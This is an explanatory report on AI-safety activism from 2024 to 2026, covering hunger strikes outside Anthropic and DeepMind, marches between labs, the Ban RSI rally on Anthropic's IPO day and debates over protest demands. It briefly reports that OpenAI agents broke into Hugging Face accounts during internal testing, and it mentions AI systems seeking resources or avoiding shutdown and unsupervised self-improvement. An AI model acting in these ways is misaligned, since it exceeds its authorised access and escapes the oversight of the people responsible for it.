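Public pressure probably did matter, but the timing of the 3 March protest means it deserves little of the credit. Before the amendment, it could have contributed at most the prospect of a crowd, since QuitGPT had already organised a demonstration at the headquarters, according to daily.dev's summary of Farrant's article. The chalk came two days before the amendment and might have reached employees, but it was a small part of a very busy weekend.

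OpenAI's staff are a more likely cause. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it, as Nolan reported. Altman made his admission in a message to employees before making it public. In a leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". This is weak evidence, because Amodei was a competitor in the middle of a dispute and later apologised for the memo's tone, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

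Lawyers and other critics had meanwhile found a specific gap in the contract, and Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protection for purchased data in its own talks. OpenAI therefore had a fix available that it could present as consistent with its stated principles. The Pentagon was also willing to agree, and one of its officials told Axios that the extra wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon really had no plans for such surveillance, it gave up very little by agreeing. The change is therefore not evidence that the same pressure could have won a ban on military work.

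### Are narrow demands easier to win?

Supporters of narrow campaigns often cite the civil rights movement. The historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, argues that the Montgomery bus boycott succeeded by targeting one bus company in one city instead of all of American segregation. He sees a similar opportunity in a ChatGPT boycott.

The comparison with the Montgomery bus boycott leaves out much of what made the boycott work. Black residents were most of the bus company's passengers, so their absence hurt it badly, and a federal court case finally ended segregation on the buses. QuitGPT never showed that it could affect OpenAI's income to a similar degree. Its target was narrow, but its grievances ranged from campaign donations to mental health, and no single action by OpenAI could satisfy it.

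Narrow demands are easier to verify, provided the relevant document is public. Anyone could read OpenAI's usage policy in 2024 to see whether the ban had returned, and anyone can check whether Google publishes a safety report on the day it releases a model. The Pentagon contract is harder to check because OpenAI published only extracts, and outsiders can't see what happens on classified systems. "Show the contract" was a good demand for that reason, and OpenAI only partly met it.

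Accusing a company of a specific breach also carries a risk for protesters, because they have to get the details right. PauseAI lost goodwill among likely allies in 2024 because it got details wrong. Its 2025 account of Google's conduct, which gave dates, was much harder to dismiss and gave politicians something they could sign.

It is much less clear whether narrow demands are easier to win. OpenAI ignored the 2024 demand, which would have required it to give up a whole class of customers. Google released some information, which was a small concession. OpenAI rewrote two surveillance clauses when its staff and customers were complaining at the same time. Three cases are too few to settle the question, but how much the lab had to give up seems to have mattered at least as much as how precise the demand was, and the size of the crowd seems to have hardly mattered.

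Many protesters at these events wanted something far bigger. If Google had granted all three of PauseAI's requests, it could still have trained its next model just as fast and would have published a better report with it. PauseAI defended the campaign by arguing that companies that get away with breaking small promises while the risks are low won't keep important ones later. This is a reasonable argument for enforcing the promises, but enforcement doesn't bring a pause closer unless governments or companies first promise to pause.

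When protesters have different grievances, it is even harder to turn a small victory into a bigger one. At the March 2026 protest, Platformer's reporter met a climate worker worried about data centres, a retired teacher who hated billionaires, and an engineer angry about the government's treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody" and said he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". The reporter wondered whether there was a coalition at all. Most of the people she spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. Switching to Anthropic made sense for someone who objected to OpenAI's military contract, but for Krueger it only moved a customer from one lab in the race to another.

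## What happened during the hunger strikes?

In September 2025, two months after PauseAI marched to Google DeepMind over its missing safety report, three people went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside DeepMind in London. They took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Reichstadter lasted longest, at 30 days. Neither company met the strikers' demands. In November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began another strike outside Anthropic, and he was still fasting on 2 December.

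| Striker | Place | First day | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September 2025 | Stopped after 30 days without a meeting |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 September 2025 | Announced on 11 September that he had stopped, after fainting |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 7 September 2025 | Still fasting on 13 September; stopped before Reichstadter |
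| Guido Reichstadter | San Francisco City Hall | September 2026 | Length unclear |
| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco | 23 November 2026 | On his tenth day on 2 December |
| Sky Parker | Anthropic, San Francisco | 24 November 2026 | Planned to fast for four days |

Press accounts disagree about several of these dates, mostly by a day or two. The strikers' own dated posts are the best guide.

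### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside the building on Howard Street where Anthropic has its offices. The board read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). He was 45, had two children, and used to run a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

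He left a letter for Dario Amodei with the security guard in the lobby. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* dates this to the first day of the strike, while Zhou's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025) gives 2 September. The first day was a public holiday, but a guard could have taken the letter on either day.

In the letter, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing advanced AI and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to endanger society. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue the strike until Amodei agreed to see him.

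He made a broader appeal in his public statement, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. He called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop, repair the harm they had already done, and make sure society knew how urgent the danger was. He wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real," and also asked everyone else who understood the risk to speak up.

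Reichstadter hoped the strike would work partly by example. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, describes it as a way to mobilise the industry's critics and to embody the threat to life that Reichstadter thinks the companies pose. Reichstadter told Wilkins that no company had a practical plan for controlling a system more capable than people. He also suggested that people lock the companies' doors shut, as he had tried to do at OpenAI, so he saw the fast as one of several tactics.

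On Tuesday 9 September he sat hunched on the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, a summary of a local news report, calls this the eighth day of his strike, but by the count on his chalkboard it was the ninth.

Three days later Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with him and said she might begin a fast too, though it is unclear whether she did. She had met him that summer at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies, and she was worried about jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use. The next morning Reichstadter spoke to Sheremet by video call and coached him on what to take. Reichstadter also told him the Bible story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if it has ten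 righteous people, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, so the strike lasted until the end of September. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) also gives 30 days but links to an article that gives 31. Both would be right if he first ate on 1 October. Anthropic had not responded, so he ended the strike without the meeting he wanted. In a closing statement he condemned a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and accused governments of protecting it.

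### Trazzi and Sheremet outside DeepMind

Trazzi, then 29, began his strike outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross on Friday 5 September. He had worked in AI for three years, mainly on safety, before turning to films and interviews. He said he was there to support Reichstadter, although Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated the strikes beforehand.

Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined the strike on the third day, according to *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025). Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* wrongly reports that Sheremet led the strike from 5 September and that Trazzi joined briefly. Waite interviewed both men outside the office, and Trazzi's dated posts support Waite's account. Pulse gives Sheremet's age as 25, which may be correct.

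Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis. He told Waite he had realised the main problem was not technical. Companies were trying to build human-level AI as fast as they could, and he thought someone had to stop them. He had co-founded a campaign group, Together Against AI. He also pointed out that Demis Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and thought someone who says such a thing should act on it.

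The two men sat in camping chairs facing the lobby, with a placard that read "Google stop the AI race", and talked to anyone who stopped, including researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices. A 28-year-old student who passed the building every day told Waite that he had never seen anyone protest there before, so he had apparently missed PauseAI's march that June.

On the fourth day, Trazzi said he was hungry and got tired more easily, even walking upstairs, but that the support energised him. On 9 September, his fifth day, he posted an open letter to Hassabis. He later said a close colleague of Hassabis had passed it on, and he assumed Hassabis had read it.

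Trazzi announced on Thursday 11 September that he had ended his fast after about a week. He had fainted, and two doctors had recommended that he stop. Sheremet was still fasting when he spoke to Reichstadter on 13 September. Sheremet had said when he joined that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, so he finished by 28 September if he kept to that limit. Davis says the London strike ended before Reichstadter's, but the exact day is unclear.

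There were also unconfirmed reports that month of a fast in India. The San Francisco Standard, whose reporters had spoken to both Reichstadter and Sheremet, counted only three strikers, all in San Francisco or London.

Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the London strike. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he offered the film as his best reply to a critic who had doubted the strike would do any good.

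### Two very different demands

Reichstadter and Trazzi used much of the same language about an emergency, but they wanted different things from the labs. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi asked Hassabis only to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Remmelt (2025) reposted his exact request in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. In the open letter, Trazzi specified companies "in the West and China". Sheremet made the same request.

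Reichstadter's statement didn't make a halt conditional on other companies pausing, and he didn't mention such a condition when he described his letter to reporters. The San Francisco Standard nevertheless reported that he, too, wanted a halt only if other companies paused.

Trazzi stated his own demand in two ways. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) quotes him as wanting Hassabis to say that he "would not release any more frontier models" if the other labs also stopped releasing them. This is much weaker than a halt to development. A lab that stopped releasing models could still train better ones and use them internally, including for AI research, so recursive self-improvement would still be possible. Trazzi asked for a halt to development in writing on 5 and 9 September, so he probably meant that and was speaking loosely to Business Insider.

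He told Waite that he had looked for a request that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He said many people had misunderstood it as a call for DeepMind to stop work the next day. He saw the statement as a first step, and told Business Insider that if enough lab leaders made it, the result would be global coordination around a pause.

Reichstadter also wanted an international agreement, one between the superpowers to prohibit advanced AI. But he wanted Anthropic to stop now and spend its resources on getting that agreement. Amodei could not have done this without giving up the company's main business, whereas Hassabis could have met Trazzi's demand with a single post and continued training models.

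### What the fasts did to the strikers

The strikers followed much the same regimen in both cities. Reichstadter took zero-calorie electrolytes, vitamins and water, so his body had to live on its reserves. The liver's store of sugar runs out after about a day without food. The body then burns mostly fat, but also breaks down muscle. It turns some of the fat into ketones, which the brain can use as fuel. Wilkins noted that Reichstadter was well into this stage, known as ketosis, on the ninth day. Reichstadter said he was "holding up okay".

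Vitamins and salts reduce some of the risks of fasting, though they don't supply energy. A few weeks without vitamin B1 can cause permanent brain damage, and a shortage of potassium can disturb the heartbeat.

Trazzi said early on that he was watching his health, that medics at King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency, and that he thought strikes of this length were relatively safe. He fainted within days. This doesn't prove him wrong, since a healthy adult who keeps drinking is very unlikely to die of hunger in a week. Fainting is common early in a fast because people lose salt and water and their blood pressure drops, and the main danger when they faint is injury from the fall.

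Reichstadter went without food about four times as long. Zhou and The San Francisco Standard both visited him in the second week, and neither mentioned a doctor checking on him.

The risk of death becomes serious later. According to *What Happens to the Human Body on Hunger Strike?* (Williamson, 2026), in January 2026 two prisoners awaiting trial in Britain had gone 61 and 68 days without food, and medical professionals said they could die at any point. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 survived for between 46 and 73 days. Reichstadter stopped about two weeks short of the earliest of those deaths, a small margin that would be smaller still for someone who started out thin or ill. Eating again after a long fast is also dangerous, because a sudden supply of carbohydrate can make blood levels of phosphate and potassium fall sharply enough to stop the heart, so doctors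 usually reintroduce food slowly.

### Callender's strike and his eight conditions

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. The location suggests that he was now trying to pressure the city government. Marchers that month were urging the city to declare a local AI emergency.

Callender began his strike outside Anthropic on Monday 23 November, four days after the company went public. According to Davis, Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus earlier that month that its technology had passed a threshold at which the company would need to take precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI). Callender had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months.

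Callender's own Thanksgiving post, from 26 November, is marked day 4 of his hunger strike, and Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) has a photograph from 30 November with a sign that reads day 8. By that count, 27 November was his fifth day, but TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) was published that day. Tom's Hardware also reported that he was on his third day. The two technology sites were probably working from posts a couple of days old.

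Sky Parker joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him at a table set with empty plates.

Callender published eight conditions and said that he would end the strike if any one of them came about. TechSpot gives the full list:

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
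| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI at home | The governor or the president |
| Callender decides that he has a better use for his time, such as finding ways to improve human cognition | Callender |
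| Someone comes up with a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Any researcher |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | No one in particular |
| Callender's health deteriorates past limits he has set | Callender, who set the limits |

Anthropic could meet the first two conditions on its own. But the halt would mean abandoning its business within days of selling shares in it, so the warning is the only condition it could plausibly meet.

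Callender wants the warning to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find many of the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down. Davis describes it as AI accomplishing its goals in unanticipated ways, which is a different problem. The warning would also have to state how long researchers have been discussing human extinction and describe the incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at other services. TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI might kill everyone. Callender wants it to tell its customers too, and much more prominently.

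Callender's main slogan was that Anthropic should "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). If Anthropic did that but kept training models in the ordinary way, it would not meet any of the eight conditions for ending the strike, as TechSpot lists them. Callender might then decide that he had better things to do, which would meet one. He also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and request a special legislative session on RSI, though a session alone wouldn't end the strike either.

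If Anthropic did add the warning, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

Reichstadter had said he would continue indefinitely, but Callender's list included conditions for stopping from the start. His health limits should make the strike safer, but neither Davis nor TechSpot says what they are. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". His fortieth day would be 1 January 2027. Of the Irish hunger strikers who died in 1981, the one who survived the shortest time without food lived less than a week beyond that point. Pho reported on 2 December that Callender was on his tenth day, which meant he had already gone longer than Trazzi.

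## Who joined the marches from lab to lab, and what did they ask for?

After his hunger strike outside DeepMind, Trazzi went with a crowd to other labs to make much the same request. In 2026 activists held several demonstrations larger than any PauseAI had held in its first two years, and at most of them people marched from one company's office to the next. The marchers generally wanted a pause. By 19 November, when Anthropic went public, the protesters outside its headquarters were asking for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

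| Date in 2026 | Route | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London: OpenAI to Google and Meta | PauseAI, with others | More than 300 | Lab chiefs publicly support a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco: Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Lab chiefs promise to pause if every other major lab does |
| 11 July | San Francisco: OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | Estimates from 200 to 400 | An international agreement to pause |
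| 20 October | San Francisco: OpenAI only | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
| November | London | Pause AI UK | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |
| 19 November | San Francisco: Anthropic only | Ban RSI, then Stop AI | Estimates from about 36 to 120 | A ban on RSI |

### The marches

In February, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI had asked companies for almost the same thing in October 2023, when its London protests drew fewer than 50 people.

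Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco on 21 March, less than three weeks after the QuitGPT protest over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic, then went on to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Reichstadter, who had fasted outside Anthropic's office six months earlier, took part. The protesters wanted Amodei to commit publicly to a pause on the condition that every other major lab paused too. Futurism reported the demand without that condition and described the march as a call for a complete stop to AI development.

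Trazzi called the March event "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". He was probably right, since earlier American protests had drawn about a hundred people at most, but the London march had been bigger.

On Saturday 11 July, his campaign marched from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay across the Fourth Street bridge to Anthropic, and finished at Google DeepMind. The San Francisco Chronicle put the crowd at over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, while other estimates go up to about 400. Hunter (2026) wrote "hundreds" in *Photos*, a picture report for the local news site Mission Local. People watched from restaurant patios and balconies, and many filmed the march on their phones.

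By then the organisers wanted an international agreement to pause frontier development, including in China, as well as a promise from each chief executive. Under their proposal, researchers who had been making models more capable would work on narrower applications or on alignment and safety. The marchers still directed their chants at Altman and Amodei, though neither could deliver an agreement that included China. At another San Francisco march in September, the organisers called for a global treaty.

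The organisers of the rally on 20 October had a different political background. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade union leaders had founded Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that launched in August to press for federal legislation on AI. It organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI's San Francisco office, as KQED reported in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". They wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could decide how AI should be built and used. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at the rally, so the two campaigns were at least on friendly terms.

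In London that November, Pause AI UK's marchers talked mostly about extinction. A 33-year-old called Chris told the Anadolu news agency that experts were warning superintelligence could arrive in as little as one or two years. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely. He considered cybersecurity an important but separate worry. Alastair, 60, called for international regulation because "nobody will win this race".

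### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for a few months after three years at OpenAI. Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge graduate, worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model is trained on huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that those developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His announcement made headlines around the world.

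He was a useful witness for the protesters because he had helped make the models, whereas many of the field's critics had worked on safety or had never worked at a lab. But his experience doesn't settle when RSI will arrive or what will happen if it does. On 19 November he told the news agency AFP that RSI could squeeze decades of research into months and lead to "highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027". His forecast was conditional on people still not understanding how AI works.

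He had also given up money by leaving Anthropic before his shares there had fully vested, according to AFP's interview in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). But he kept his stake in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called it "blood money", then said, "I like money, bro." People mocked him for it online. A few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, though he had not chosen which.

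Coxon, who was at a rally, told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time. He now considered AI a political problem and believed that only political action would slow the companies down.

### The rally on flotation day

Stop AI protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on Tuesday 17 November with a song about the AI race that ended "we kiss our privacy goodbye", according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record, and two protests met at the building that day.

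A campaign called Ban RSI held the first one in the late morning, having planned it only a couple of days in advance. A charter bus brought people from Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers live and work. One organiser taped the property line on the pavement so that everyone could stay on the public side. The building's guards, who had been asking people not to sit on a ledge, thanked him.

The number of people there is disputed:

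- The Guardian found about three dozen people from two groups by 11 am, according to UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*.
- The San Francisco Standard counted roughly 120 at around 11 am, in a report reposted as La Vie Zine's *Anthropic’s IPO day marked by celebration, caution, and protests* (2026).
- AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred, without giving an hour.
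- KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) gave a figure of over 100, also without an hour.

The first two estimates can both be right if the Guardian's reporter counted before the bus arrived. A peak of 100 to 120 seems likely. That is well below July's turnout, but the march was on a Thursday in a week of heavy rain, and the organisers had hardly any time to publicise it.

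The protesters practised chants such as "Ban RSI, we don't want to die!" Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI called for a global ban and said that AI systems should not create other AI systems. Kokotajlo, who had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could harm humanity, told the crowd that the public was becoming more aware of the danger. He also compared autonomous AI development to the work of a mad scientist in a comic book. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, and David Krueger, who had addressed the OpenAI protest in March, also spoke.

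Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies to secure a complete ban. "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," he said of the people buying shares, according to IBTimes UK. "We have to stop RSI." He also told AFP that Anthropic "should refuse to do RSI", which is a different request. Anthropic could lobby for a ban while continuing to automate its research, but a refusal would take effect immediately and might leave it behind its rivals. Coxon seems to have wanted both. In the French version of the interview, published by Boursorama (2026), he added that things were moving so fast that OpenAI and Anthropic had no choice but to coordinate and slow down.

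Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years, worried that once Anthropic went public, shareholders might push it to protect its lead by developing AI more aggressively. That is plausible, although Anthropic had private investors and strong competitors long before then.

Some drivers honked in support. A construction worker shook his fist and told the protesters to get a job.

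### The blockade

Stop AI began blocking the doors at about noon, according to KTVU. The San Francisco Standard's photographs show five people starting the sit-in: Reichstadter, Wynd Kaufmyn, Ferrara Pan, Cynthia Papermaster of the anti-war group Code Pink, and a protester who did not give a name. Kaufmyn had gone to jail in August for chaining OpenAI's doors. Papermaster invited people from the Ban RSI rally to join the sit-in, but few seem to have done so.

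Police made the arrests at the building owner's request. By 2:30 pm they had handcuffed at least four people, Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Most of the crowd had left by then, and the rest chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one protester away. The police then lined up in front of the entrance while Stop AI members walked around the building with signs. A police lieutenant said the four, including Reichstadter, would each get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

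The two groups had very different ideas of how to behave outside a lab, but some headlines that day did not distinguish between their events. KQED and Mission Local both led with the arrests, so a reader who saw only the headlines would not have known that Ban RSI had taken care to keep its own supporters off private property.

In New York, about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange. Their main concerns were that pension savers would lose money if AI shares crashed and that the US military uses Claude. Police arrested at least four protesters who tried to block the door, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*.

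### Too friendly to Anthropic?

One participant thought the Ban RSI rally had been too polite. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) praised the turnout, the energy and the single clear message, but complained that the protesters treated Anthropic as a friend who had let them down. One sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Hardly anyone walking past would have understood another, "What did METR see?", which referred to an organisation that tests AI models and had recently reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

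At the end of one speech, the speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement (RSI), not the company. Tadepalli felt that the correction had ruined a powerful line. He argued that if protesters sounded like a family quarreling, reporters would not believe there was an emergency.

He had helped organise a strike by University of California graduate students in 2022. Many strikers liked their supervisors but did not soften their demands, and he said the professors he talked to understood. He expected safety-minded staff at Anthropic to understand too.

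The comparison is helpful up to a point. A professor could support the strike and keep the same job afterwards, but a researcher who is automating AI development might lose theirs under a ban. The speaker's correction was accurate, because the rally was asking Anthropic to stop one kind of work. Stop AI was also at the door, and people who wanted the whole company to close could have joined them. Tadepalli's point about the signs is stronger, since a placard that only an Anthropic employee can understand tells other people nothing. He also admitted that the organisers might have thought about all this more than he had.

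### How much the protesters agreed

Safety researchers and former lab staff gave most of the speeches on 19 November, but the year's protests drew a broader crowd. In July it included university students, people who worked in AI and long-time San Francisco residents. Some people belonged to several of these groups. Aleesa Carbo was a student at Johns Hopkins University and an AI researcher on the MATS fellowship, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Many former fellows work at labs, including Anthropic. Carbo supported the technology but was alarmed that companies were racing to release systems they did not fully understand. She doubted that marches alone would change much, but thought they might get people to contact their representatives.

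Sam Watts, who worked in AI cybersecurity and was visiting from London, came on the bus from Berkeley. He complained that the law regulates AI less than making a pizza. Someone could accept this argument for ordinary safety rules without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

Most of the protesters agreed that development was moving too fast and that governments should act, but they agreed much less about whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) should ever be built. On flotation day people chanted "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). The chant implies that someone may eventually build ASI, whereas Stop AI wants nobody ever to build it. A banner outside OpenAI in July read "AI is not inevitable", which could fit either view.

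They also disagreed about ordinary use of AI. QuitGPT wanted people to give up ChatGPT. Coxon told AFP that chatbots were useful and people should keep using them, as long as they remembered that companies were working towards systems that could do every kind of human labour. The October protesters cared about water and corporate power, which a ban on RSI would do little to address directly.

### From a pause to a ban

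Concern about RSI predates November. Joseph Miller described it outside DeepMind in 2023, and in March 2026 Trazzi said his campaign wanted a pause because of AI that could automate AI research. In November, Ban RSI demanded a ban on RSI itself.

Several events that year made RSI seem closer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. This showed that a lab could lose control of its own models, though it was not RSI. Coxon resigned in September. Anthropic discussed policy changes to keep people in control and conceded in its prospectus that unsupervised RSI would be unsafe, so the protesters could tell its new shareholders that the company had already admitted the danger.

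The new demand only partly replaced the old one. The London marchers in November still wanted a pause in training, and "Freeze AI now" signs appeared at the Ban RSI rally. Four days later, Callender began his hunger strike outside Anthropic under the slogan "stop doing RSI", but his conditions included a halt to research, which went much further than the slogan.

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would restrict less of the labs' work than a pause, but it could last longer, since a pause is temporary and "ban" suggests no end date. A ban is also easier to explain to someone who likes using Claude.

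The ban's scope is hard to define. Under von Arx's rule that AI systems should not create other AI systems, a lab might have to stop using AI to write the code for its next model. Tadepalli understood the demand as a ban on any system that could build a more capable one. This would be closer to a pause, because a lab can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it and might have to stop well short of the limit to be safe. But if the ban covered only unsupervised work, Anthropic could say it already agreed and continue to automate most of its research with a few people supervising.

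A ban on RSI might also be harder to check than a pause. Tom's Hardware pointed out that an AI treaty would be hard to enforce because training needs only data centres with the right hardware and is otherwise invisible. Inspectors enforcing a pause could at least look for the large amounts of computing power that a big training run uses. To enforce a ban on RSI, they would also have to find out who had designed the model and how closely anyone had supervised the work. The protesters would need to settle these details before a government could turn their demand into law.

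## Why target the labs that talk most about safety?

Every confirmed hunger strike outside a lab has been at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A lab whose chief executive says that AI might kill everyone seems an odd one to picket. Wilkins noted this when he interviewed Reichstadter outside Anthropic, because Amodei had dismissed AGI as a "marketing term" and seemed more sober than his rivals. Trazzi called Anthropic "the more safety-conscious actor" and accepted that, at first glance, protesting against the most reckless companies would make more sense.

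### The activists' reasons

A few hours before he began his own strike at DeepMind, Trazzi posted a comment on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* explaining why Anthropic might be the right place for Reichstadter's. He gave five reasons:

- Stop AI had already got into trouble for chaining OpenAI's doors, so guards there would probably have removed a striker sooner.
- Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company.
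- Amodei had said on a podcast that he had done more than any other lab chief to warn the public. He would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker.
- Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's.
- A strike at one lab would probably lead to strikes at others.

Trazzi fulfilled the last prediction himself. Reichstadter never got his meeting, but this doesn't prove Trazzi wrong, because he had said only that a meeting was more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

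Reichstadter's own reasons were more moral than tactical. "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," he told The San Francisco Standard, and he said the same of his children's lives. He told Wilkins that no AI company had a right to endanger people "consciously". If Amodei would not stop, he said, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

These statements contain several different arguments, and some are much better than others.

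### Holding leaders to their words

Reichstadter argues that someone who knows his work could kill other people, and has not asked their permission, must either stop or justify himself to them. Amodei has said that his own work carries this risk, so Reichstadter concludes that Amodei must either stop or justify himself to the people he endangers.

Because Amodei had admitted the danger, Reichstadter could skip the question of whether the risk is real and ask who had agreed to take it. The admission does not make Anthropic any worse than its rivals, since an executive who denied the danger would put people at just as much risk.

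Amodei could accept both premises and reply that other companies would build the technology anyway, less carefully, and that people are safer with Anthropic in the race. Someone who sincerely believes this is not a hypocrite, though he may be wrong. Reichstadter's request for an explanation was more reasonable than it might seem, because he was asking Amodei to defend that belief to someone who bore the risk.

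One objection is that this kind of protest punishes candour. If only executives who admit the danger face hunger strikes, others will learn to keep quiet. There is some evidence that companies react to pressure in this way. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT Austin, 2017) reports research finding that boycotted firms turned to political tactics that required less disclosure and were harder to trace, rather than simply withdrawing from politics. Political influence differs from warnings about extinction, but the incentive is similar.

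So far, the labs have not stopped warning about AI risks. Anthropic warned investors about recursive self-improvement in its prospectus, more than a year after Reichstadter's strike. This is weak evidence that the labs are still willing to speak openly, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks. Activists reply that a warning means little if the company carries on as before, which was Sheremet's complaint about Hassabis. But they would lose one of their arguments if the warnings stopped. Futurism quoted Trazzi at the March 2026 march as saying that it was "the lab CEOs themselves" who called the risk real.

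### Persuading the staff

The case for addressing employees assumes that many of them share the protesters' fear, that a protest can move them to act on it, and that the company needs them enough to care. Trazzi's evidence was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024. His impression was that the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, a large investor, and from safety-conscious employees. If he was right, the staff had some influence over company policy.

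The first premise is easy to accept, but the second is harder because people who worry about AI and work at a lab have usually heard the arguments against working there and taken the job anyway. Mikhail Samin, who had criticised PauseAI's notice for its 2024 OpenAI protest, said that some people at DeepMind thought catastrophe more likely than Yudkowsky did. He expected them to sympathise with the strikers but doubted that they would change what they were doing.

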